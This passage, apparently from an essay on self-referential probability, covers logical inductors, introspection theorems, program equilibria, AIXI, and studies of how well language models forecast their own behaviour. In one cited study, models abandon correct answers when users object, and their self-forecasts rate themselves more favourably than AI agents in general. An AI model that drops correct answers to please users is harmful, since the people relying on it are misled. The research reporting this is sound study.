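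The introspection theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can generate in polynomial time. On day n, the inductor also prices the claim that today's price of φₙ lies between two given bounds. The price of this claim tends to 1 on days when the price of φₙ is inside the bounds by a certain margin, and to 0 on days when it is outside by that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero over time. This resembles open-interval reflection, except that the inductor becomes nearly certain rather than certain, and also learns to reject false claims about its prices.

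The probabilistic liar χₙ is a sentence that is true exactly if its price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price tends to p as n grows. For p = 1/2, we can see roughly why by considering two traders.

1. The first trader buys χₙ only at prices below 50 cents, and buys a whole share if the price is 49 cents or less. Whenever it buys, χₙ is true, so it earns at least 50 cents per share.
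2. If it waits for each result before it buys again, it never has more than 50 cents at risk. Its profits would be unlimited if the price was 49 cents or less on infinitely many days, so that can't happen.
3. The second trader sells χₙ only at prices above 50 cents. It rules out infinitely many days with prices of 51 cents or more.
4. Other traders do the same for narrower ranges around 50 cents.

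The same reasoning applies to the puzzle about whether you will give this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that a friend will check your answer with a precise brain scanner. Once an inductor has learned how such claims work, it prices the claim at about 80 cents before the appointed time. At the appointed time, the price is so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can reliably predict which side it will fall on. Afterwards, the deductive process calculates the exact price, and a share in the claim becomes worth a dollar if that price was below 80 cents and nothing otherwise.

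The self-supporting sentence is more of a problem. If ηₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is at least 50 cents, prices of zero and a dollar both confirm themselves, as before, and I see nothing in the criterion that favours either. The outcome probably depends on the order in which the program tries prices, not on any fact about handstands.

### Trust in later prices

The inductor also forecasts its own future prices. For any suitable sequence of sentences, today's price tends to match today's expectation of the price on a given later day. So an inductor that has learned the pattern won't price a sentence at 30 cents when its expected price for next month is 60 cents. Today's price also tends to match today's expectation of that same price, so the inductor obeys expectation reflection in the long run.

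A stronger theorem shows that the inductor would defer to its future opinion if it learned it. Roughly, if it learned that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it would now give φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if φ seems unlikely today. A system should treat its own further thinking this way if more thinking usually improves its opinions.

The theorem uses a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes the threshold, because a sharp cutoff would make it fail for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be true exactly if its price on some later day is below 50 cents. If that price is at least 50 cents, φ is false, and the inductor learns this. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor gives φ a very low probability conditional on the later price being exactly 50 cents, but roughly 50% conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents.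 The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still know about particular cases where its later self will be wrong.

In these theorems, the later self is the same program run for longer. An AI system that rewrites its own code would need a further argument to extend this trust to its successor.

### Why there is no error bound for a given day

All these results describe what happens as n grows. The criterion rules out unlimited profits, which no trader can make in finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. For example, it could price "1 + 1 = 3" at a dollar for the first million days and still meet the criterion.

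Their particular program is more constrained than that, but the constraint adds little protection. Because of the weights in the construction, the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of one dollar, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If this trader earns ten cents from each instance of some mistake, the limit allows the inductor to make the mistake about 8 × 10³¹ times and doesn't determine on which days.

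A better analysis cannot supply a general bound, because no program can calculate, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable.

1. Given any sentence φ, we could search for a proof of it. At the same time, we could search for a margin ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε.
2. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does.
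3. If φ is not provable, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds.
4. We could therefore find out whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

The theorems also concern sequences of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that for a particular sentence φ on a particular day, it is hard to say whether the inductor will estimate its own price for φ accurately, because it may not yet have learned how φ relates to the sentence about φ's price.

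The traders run in polynomial time, but the inductor is far slower. For example, if the traders' orders mention 100 sentences and the program considers only whole-cent prices, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible price lists, and the program may have to check each against 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They leave its running time unspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. They expect a trade-off between how long each day's computation takes and how many days the prices take to converge.

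### The inductor on the five tests

A logical inductor is the first of these constructions to give a computable probability for every sentence on every day. For π-like sentences, that probability approaches the threshold. The guarantees apply to the limits of these probabilities, which are only limit-computable, so a designer can compute today's probability but will never see the values that the guarantees cover.

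On the third test, self-trust, the inductor does better than a reasoner with open-interval reflection, which gives probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and reflective. An inductor for Peano arithmetic has coherent limiting prices only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function f and large enough n, its price on day n is close to 1 for the claim that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. Its price for the claim of consistency with no limit on proof length tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Because that number isn't 0, the inductor can condition on the claim, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic plus that claim.

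The gap between trusting every instance of a general claim and trusting the claim itself is unavoidable, because no computable method can both have coherent limiting credences and become certain of every true universal claim as it sees more and more instances. The revision theory has a similar gap, as McGee's sentence shows.

The inductor gives an agent little help in making choices. Garrabrant and colleagues state that it is not a decision-making algorithm and cannot concentrate its effort on the sentences that matter for a decision. The agent with the two banknotes would again have to evaluate an option that it never takes. Suppose it faces the choice every day and always takes the ten. Shares in "I take the five today" and "I take the five today and get five dollars" all become worthless. The agent estimates the value of taking the five from the ratio of these two prices. As both prices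 approach zero, traders have less to gain by correcting the ratio, so it can stay badly wrong.

For the last test, suppose Alice's boss decides each day whether to promote her, after reading her exact price from a printout. Her price tends to 50 cents, and no permitted trader can profit from it without limit. But 1/2 isn't a stable credence. Because she is either promoted or refused each day, the bookmaker who could profit from any credence of hers would earn about 50 cents a day. The criterion excludes him because his orders change abruptly at the threshold. This is a serious limitation for a designer, because a predictor that can inspect a program's memory can read the digits that permitted traders can't react to.

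Predictors are easier to deal with when they don't react to the exact probability a reasoner assigns. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests logical induction for an agent that faces an unfamiliar program. He contrasts it with FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor can assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues. This is a natural use of the theory, but the theorems would protect an agent only over a long series of such encounters, not in the first one.

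### Language models as forecasters of themselves

A logical inductor learns about itself because some of its traders bet on statements about its prices. Language models normally get no comparable feedback, so researchers have to test whether they have any self-knowledge.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. They reported in *Looking Inward* that these models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it, and took this as a sign of privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later objection, that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are. This could explain the result, since a model is most similar to itself, and the researchers who raised the objection found no advantage in self-prediction beyond that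 similarity.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that even the most capable models it tested had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request, which associations they would make and how difficult they would find a question. In one task, models had to write a question that they would fail to answer, and supply the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. They could have multiplied two large primes, given the product and asked for a digit of each factor. None of the models made the mistaken objection that no such question exists.

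Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared self-prediction with a wider range of alternatives. They used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They first measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In one evaluation, for example, this was how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, measured separately for each exam subject. They then asked for forecasts of these rates and calculated the correlation between forecast and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

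| Information given | Forecast about itself | Forecast about capable AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions, a model's forecast about itself was no better than its forecast about AI agents in general (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). The average of other models' forecasts about themselves matched the model's behaviour better than its own forecast did. The best predictor was the average of the other models' measured behaviour, which reached 0.53.

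Models also showed no special advantage in using their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its measured behaviour under other conditions, its forecasts reached 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Forecasts that a model made from the exact questions matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The larger frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the results are too uncertain to rule out a small one.

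Asking about the model itself did change the answers in one way. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and a bias in their own favour. With the exact questions, a model's forecasts added some information beyond other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12), which may reflect some self-knowledge but could also come from reading the questions well.

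These tests are only loosely related to the introspection principle, which concerns a reasoner's certainty about its own credences. They require a system to estimate how often it behaves in certain ways, and a system could know all its current credences and still be bad at estimating its overall behaviour across hundreds of situations.

### Forecasts of success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate the probability that they would succeed at a task. The first of three experiments used 1,140 short Python problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. The models made their forecasts separately from their attempts, so a forecast could not affect the result.

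In the second experiment, the forecasts mattered for a decision. Each model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. If it accepted, it gained a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per offer. The model could see earlier offers and results, which gave it some of the feedback that traders give an inductor.

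By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and they hardly got better at picking out the tasks they could do. After nine offers, all models still predicted a success rate above 50%. But their decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, so most of the loss came from poor self-models rather than poor choices.

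A pessimistic forecast in this experiment could lead a model to decline a task. Barkan and colleagues compared the forecast with whether the model was able to solve the task, not whether it tried, so declining couldn't make the forecast wrong, and nothing in the experiment plays the role of Alice's boss.

The third experiment comes closer to a forecast that could affect whether it comes true. Models worked on 500 software problems that required many steps, and gave a new probability of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only one of the ten models tested, GPT 4o, became substantially less overconfident. A low forecast halfway through might prompt a model to check its work and then succeed. But the experiment measures how accurate the forecasts are, so such an effect would only add noise.

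### Training a model to know itself changes the model

Blandfort and Pawar found one case where learning to forecast a behaviour changed the behaviour. They trained four models on records of how readily each said yes to various kinds of questions, then tested them on 40 categories left out of the training. They also measured the models' behaviour again after training. The table gives the correlations between forecasts and behaviour, and the average change in behaviour.

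| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The training records describe the model's old behaviour, but the trained model has to predict its new behaviour, and the same weights produce both its forecasts and its behaviour. They conclude that a trained model's forecasts partly describe its old behaviour. The figures for Qwen support this, since its forecasts match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The figures for Llama, as printed, show the opposite, although its behaviour changed the most, so the evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The evidence that the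 behaviour changed is clearer. A designer could measure the new behaviour and train again, hoping that the behaviour eventually stops changing, but one round doesn't show whether it would.

The gains were also narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training of Binder and colleagues, Llama's accuracy at predicting features of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its forecasts of how it tends to behave across situations barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach the model to report information about the coming response that is already present when it processes a prompt, but that no single prompt contains the overall rate of a behavior.

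In this case, the feedback comes from the training process, and nobody reads a forecast and reacts to it. None of these studies tests a model on a forecast that could become false because the model or a predictor acts on it. Blandfort and Pawar's framework assumes that asking a model about its behaviour has no influence on that behaviour. The studies therefore measure self-prediction where no paradox can arise, and a good score would be no evidence that a model could cope with Alice's boss. An experimenter could easily imitate the boss by asking a model how likely it is to choose option A, showing it the number it gave, and then rewarding it for choosing A only if that number was below 1/2.

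## Does being bounded make the formal semantics irrelevant?

A language model can estimate its own success rate without using any theory of truth or probability, and researchers can test whether the estimate is accurate. Someone who builds such systems might therefore conclude that fixed points and transfinite sequences are irrelevant to their work.

1. Every system that anyone builds runs a finite procedure, and many of its answers are approximate.
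2. What a designer needs to know about a finite procedure comes from the theory of that procedure and from tests.
3. Sentences like π hardly ever come up in use, and do little harm when they do.
4. So the formal semantics of self-referential probability gives designers no guidance.

Nobody seems to have defended this exact argument in print. Meulemans and colleagues come closest to its starting point, in a paper mostly about an uncomputable ideal. They observe that a transformer trained on data from agents that predict one another always returns a prediction. It can't get stuck in "I predict that you predict that I predict" because it doesn't simulate the agents. Demski and Garrabrant think the conceptual problems matter, but they concede that evolution built human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of those problems.

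The first premise is plainly true. A few lines of code are enough to test how much follows from it.

### Self-simulation to a fixed depth

A program that predicts its own output by running itself, and then outputs the opposite, would run forever unless we limited its depth. Suppose that at depth 0 it outputs a default, say 0, and at depth k it runs itself at depth k − 1 and reverses the result. It then outputs 1 at depth 1, 0 at depth 2, 1 at depth 3, and so on. This is a revision sequence in finite form, where the default is the initial guess and each level of simulation is a stage.

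Suppose a designer ships the program with a depth of 20. It outputs 0 in every test, and the tests are reproducible. A year later, faster hardware allows a depth of 21, and every answer changes. Anyone could have found the problem by comparing two neighbouring depths, which takes almost no effort, but most engineers expect a deeper search to give a better answer and would have had little reason to check.

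In simple cases, we can predict how such a program will behave. Suppose it runs itself once, at the next lower depth, and its output, 0 or 1, depends only on the result. It can then follow one of four rules: always output 0, always output 1, copy the result, or reverse it. If it copies the result, it outputs the default at every depth. Running the program at depth 1 with each default shows which rule it follows, and therefore what it will do at every other depth. This is the sort of practical theory that the second premise describes. It also reproduces Kripke's classification, since the two constant rules correspond to grounded sentences, the copying rule to η and the reversing rule to π.

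### Stopping at random

Now suppose the program stops at each level with probability 0.1 and outputs the default d, and otherwise runs itself afresh and outputs the opposite of that run's result. The chance that it is still running after n levels is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so it halts with probability 1. It takes ten runs on average, including the first.

Let ε be the chance of stopping and q the probability that the program outputs 1. The simulated program is the same program, so it also outputs 1 with probability q. Therefore

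q = εd + (1 − ε)(1 − q), which gives q = (1 − ε + εd) / (2 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, q is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, if the default is 0, and 1/1.9, or about 0.526, if the default is 1. We get the same numbers by averaging the fixed-depth answers, with weight 0.1 for depth 0, 0.09 for depth 1, 0.081 for depth 2, and so on. As ε shrinks, both values approach 1/2. The frequencies of π under revision also converge to 1/2, and a reflective oracle must answer yes to the corresponding query with probability 1/2.

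If the program copies the simulation's output instead of reversing it, the equation becomes q = εd + (1 − ε)q, so q = d.

| Chance of stopping at each level | Average number of runs | Reverses, default 0 | Reverses, default 1 | Copies, default 0 | Copies, default 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0 | 1 |

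The default has little effect on the reversing program's output when ε is small, but it completely determines the copying program's output, however rarely a run stops at any given level.

Game theorists have published programs of the copying kind for *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs' source code before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against one that differed only trivially. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Two copies of the program always cooperate, as the last column of the table shows. If a programmer changed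 its default from "cooperate" to "defect", two copies would always defect.

*FairBot* instead relies on proof, cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will. But it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, though a program can still run the network.

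### Why a program can't sample itself freely

A single simulation gives a program one random sample of its own behaviour. To find out whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, it would need many samples. Cooper and colleagues show what goes wrong. Suppose each run starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε and none otherwise, and let h be the probability that the whole process halts. Then

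h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε = 0.1 this equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/9, and the correct one is 1/9. The chance that the first run stops at once is 0.1. The chance that the process ends within one further level is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.109, and within two it is about 0.1107. These numbers approach 1/9 but never exceed it. So h is the least fixed point of the equation, and we reach it as Kripke reached his least fixed point, by starting with nothing and adding what each round establishes. An engineer who chose the other root, 1, would expect the program always to halt, but it hangs eight times out of nine.

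Cooper and colleagues prove that the chance of halting is below 1 whenever a run starts more than one simulation on average. To be sure of halting, a program of this design that takes 100 samples of itself on some runs must stop and output its default on at least 99% of them. It could hardly read a probability exactly, as Alice's boss reads hers.

Their own programs avoid this by first choosing a random "time step". A program at step 5 may simulate itself and its opponents any number of times, but only at steps 1 to 4. It ensures this by controlling the random numbers it passes to the simulations. The simulations still multiply at every level, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite if the program runs every one. But most of them are duplicates, and if the program stores its results, the running time grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided that its rule for choosing a move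 is fast to compute. Cooper and colleagues think of this as a simulated repeated game, but we could equally describe it as a revision sequence that ends at a random stage.

They also find a limit to what simulation can achieve. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. If they all cooperate, they get ten each, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split, which costs one gold piece and works only if two pirates do it. Simulation can sustain full cooperation if the pirates' programs read the same random numbers but, under a mild condition about halting, not if each program has its own.

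1. A program sees only what the others do at earlier time steps than its own, so it can't punish a defection that happens at its own step or later.
2. Suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever her step is at least t, where t is the largest number for which this happens at least 3/4 of the time.
3. To deter her, pirate 2 must be at step t + 1 or later at least 3/4 of the time.
4. Pirate 2 could then try the same trick from step t + 1. To deter him, pirate 1 must be at step t + 2 or later at least 3/4 of the time.
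5. But t was the largest number for which she is that late that often.

So the second premise is at least half right. Researchers proved results about halting, running time and what simulation can enforce by studying programs, without needing a semantics for a probability predicate. But the study of these programs relies on self-consistency equations, least solutions and staged revision, which are also the main tools of the semantics. The boundary between a procedure's "own theory" and the theory of self-reference is therefore not clear enough to support the argument.

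Tests alone would not have been enough. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that prints a series of ones, where a single zero would be a catastrophe. If we can't understand the code and know only its length, we can be sure it will never print a zero only after watching it for longer than the slowest program of that length takes to print its first zero. That time grows faster than any computable function of the length. This is a worst case that affects all testing, whether or not the program refers to itself, and the semantics does not shorten the wait.

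### Copies, predictors and noise

The third premise concerns how often such cases arise and how much they matter. Deploying the same software on two delivery robots can be enough to create one, even if nobody writes π into that software. Suppose the robots reach a warehouse with two loading bays at the same time. Each is programmed to take the bay that the other won't, and predicts the other's choice by running its own software. Each robot's program is therefore meant to do the opposite of what its copy does. If they simulate to a fixed depth, they always choose the same bay and block each other, whatever the depth. If they stop at random and toss their own coins, they collide about half the time.

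Such cases may become more common as more agents share a base model. Meulemans and colleagues add that agents trained separately can also arrive at similar solutions to the same task. They also prove that a predictor that favours simple explanations, by giving more weight to shorter programs, can't in general treat an agent and its surroundings as independent. A world that contains two similar programs takes less space to describe than one with two unrelated programs, because the description can use the same code twice. A robot that reasoned this way would expect a collision at whichever bay it was sure to choose, and could improve its chances only by randomising.

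Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a trained model could improve an uncertain prediction by reasoning explicitly through k levels of mutual prediction. The extra computation can bring an imperfect model closer to the ideal answer, even though it adds no information. That seems right when successive levels converge. In the robots' case they don't, so reasoning through six levels brings a model no closer to the right answer than reasoning through five.

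Noise often helps. Suppose the program that reverses its simulation's output mistakenly copies it 5% of the time at each level. Each level then shrinks the distance between the program's probability of outputting 1 and 1/2 by a tenth. At depth 20, that probability is 0.44 or 0.56, depending on the default, whereas without noise it would be 0 or 1. Noise helps with predictors too, as it did when Alice's boss misread her credence. Numbering the robots and having the odd-numbered one take the left bay would also solve their problem.

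So the premise is often right about harm even where it is wrong about frequency. But software tends to lack the protection that noise gives people. Engineers try to make programs deterministic so that they can reproduce faults, and a predictor with access to a program's memory can read a stored credence to the last digit. Noise can also do damage. If two copies of Oesterheld's program each make mistakes 5% of the time when they copy, and stop with probability 0.1, they cooperate only about 76% of the time.

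### The case for semantics as a specification

Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while using basic concepts that break down when an agent is part of its world. They say they aren't imagining that future AI systems will be "written in second-order logic", and in most cases they don't try to connect each theoretical problem to a particular failure. On this view, a semantics is something like a specification that helps people decide what to require of the systems they run, even though nobody runs the semantics itself.

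For example, the formal semantics can show which principles are compatible. Campbell-Moore's conflict between coherence and introspection involves only π, the claim that π has probability at least 1/2, and the negation of that claim. A system with credences in just these three sentences therefore faces the same conflict as a system that knows all of arithmetic.

The wrong kind of approximation doesn't help either. Suppose a system is always at least 90% sure of the truth about whether its credence in π reaches 1/2. Suppose also that its credences in equivalent sentences differ by at most 0.1, and that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to within 0.1 of 1.

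1. If its credence in π is at least 1/2, its credence that this is so is at least 0.9. Its credence in the negation is then at most 0.2, so its credence in π is at most 0.3, which is a contradiction.
2. If its credence in π is below 1/2, its credence that this is so is at least 0.9. That claim is equivalent to π, so its credence in π is at least 0.8, which is again a contradiction.

No system can always be 90% sure which side of 1/2 its own credences are on. Open-interval reflection allows for this by letting the system be uncertain about which side some of them are on. If a designer required 90% certainty anyway, the system would keep failing tests. Each failure might suggest a repair, but no test would show that every repair was bound to fail.

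A semantics can also identify what an approximation should approach. If one version of a program outputs 1 with probability 0.474 and another with probability 0.526, neither is correct, and lowering ε improves both. Similarly, Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots with unlimited time to search for proofs will cooperate. Levine describes a version by Andrew Critch that searches only proofs of up to k symbols and cooperates with a copy of itself once k is large enough. Someone who tested it only with small values of k and saw it defect might have abandoned a sound idea.

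Finally, when there are several self-consistent answers, the semantics can help a designer notice a choice they would otherwise miss. When a program that copies its opponent plays against a copy of itself, "always cooperate" and "always defect" are both consistent. In Oesterheld's program, the line of code that sets the default determines which the two copies do, though it seems to be there only to make the program halt.

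### Where the specification runs out

Consistency doesn't determine which of the two consistent answers to prefer. Oesterheld's default is "cooperate" because mutual cooperation is better for both players, a reason that comes from the prisoner's dilemma and not from fixed points. The definition of a reflective oracle leaves the same choice open, as the self-driving car example showed.

Limit-computable values are also of limited use as a target because they come with no bound on how long a program must run to get close to them. As Wyeth and colleagues put it, a program can approximate them only to "arbitrary but unknown precision", which an engineer might not call an approximation at all. The theory of FairBot has a similar gap, since nobody has worked out an explicit value of k at which two copies start to cooperate. Levine lists this as an open problem and says that a suitable bound would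 show how much computation is enough for cooperation, not only that cooperation is possible.

The argument from boundedness is strongest against the transfinite part of the theory. Everything in this section needed only a rule for how an output responds to a prediction, some continuity, and a way to randomize. Continuity alone guarantees a stable value for a single probability, and Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of probabilities. Transfinite revision matters to a reasoner that makes general claims about everything it will ever prove, and few deployed systems do this.

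### What makes an uncomputable ideal useful

Designers sometimes learn from ideals that nobody can compute. Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. No computer can do this, but the theory is a standard reference point for machine learning, largely because of a simple guarantee.

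1. Let w be the weight of the program that actually produces the data. The mixture of all the programs gives any series of observations at least w times the probability that this program gives it.
2. We can measure a forecaster's loss in bits, where giving probability 1/2 to what actually happens costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and so on.
3. The mixture's total loss is then never more than log₂(1/w) bits above that of the true program, however long the series. For a program of 300 bits with weight 2⁻³⁰⁰, the difference is at most 300 bits.

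None of these steps requires the mixture to include *every* program. If a meteorologist mixes 1,000 weather models in equal proportions, her total log loss will never exceed that of the best model by more than ten bits, and she can run the mixture on a laptop.

Idealized models can also be used to test common assumptions. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action, and treats the agent as separate from its world. The obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its observations, but researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) showed that the failure is real but narrower than assumed. They studied the modified agent in a world where each observation repeats the agent's last action, and proved that for some action sequences, it never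 settles on this pattern. They also proved that if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic world in the class they consider, whatever the actions. They don't know whether the agent without rescaling would ever choose the actions that keep it from learning the pattern.

By this standard, an uncomputable ideal is useful to designers if they can reduce it to a program that runs and keeps a definite part of the guarantee. Some of the theory of type-free probability meets this standard. Kripke's rounds can be stopped at any time, and the verdicts reached by then are final. For the randomly stopped program, designers can calculate how many runs a given accuracy needs. Its distance from 1/2 is ε/(4 − 2ε), so getting within 0.01 takes an ε of about 0.039, or about 26 runs on average. A logical inductor is a borderline case, because the limits on what its traders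 can win are explicit but astronomically large. The complete Kripke fixed point and a reflective assignment over all of arithmetic don't meet the standard, because no finite amount of computation comes with an error bound for the whole.

Reflective oracles fit the standard less neatly. Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI with a reflective oracle is an underappreciated approach, partly because, as far as anyone has shown, it is easier to approximate than AIXI itself. In this case, letting the agent's hypotheses include agents like itself made the ideal more computable. They think its serious limitation is that it still models an agent with unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement. An embedded reasoner might rewrite itself to think faster, which an agent with unlimited time to think has no obvious reason to do.
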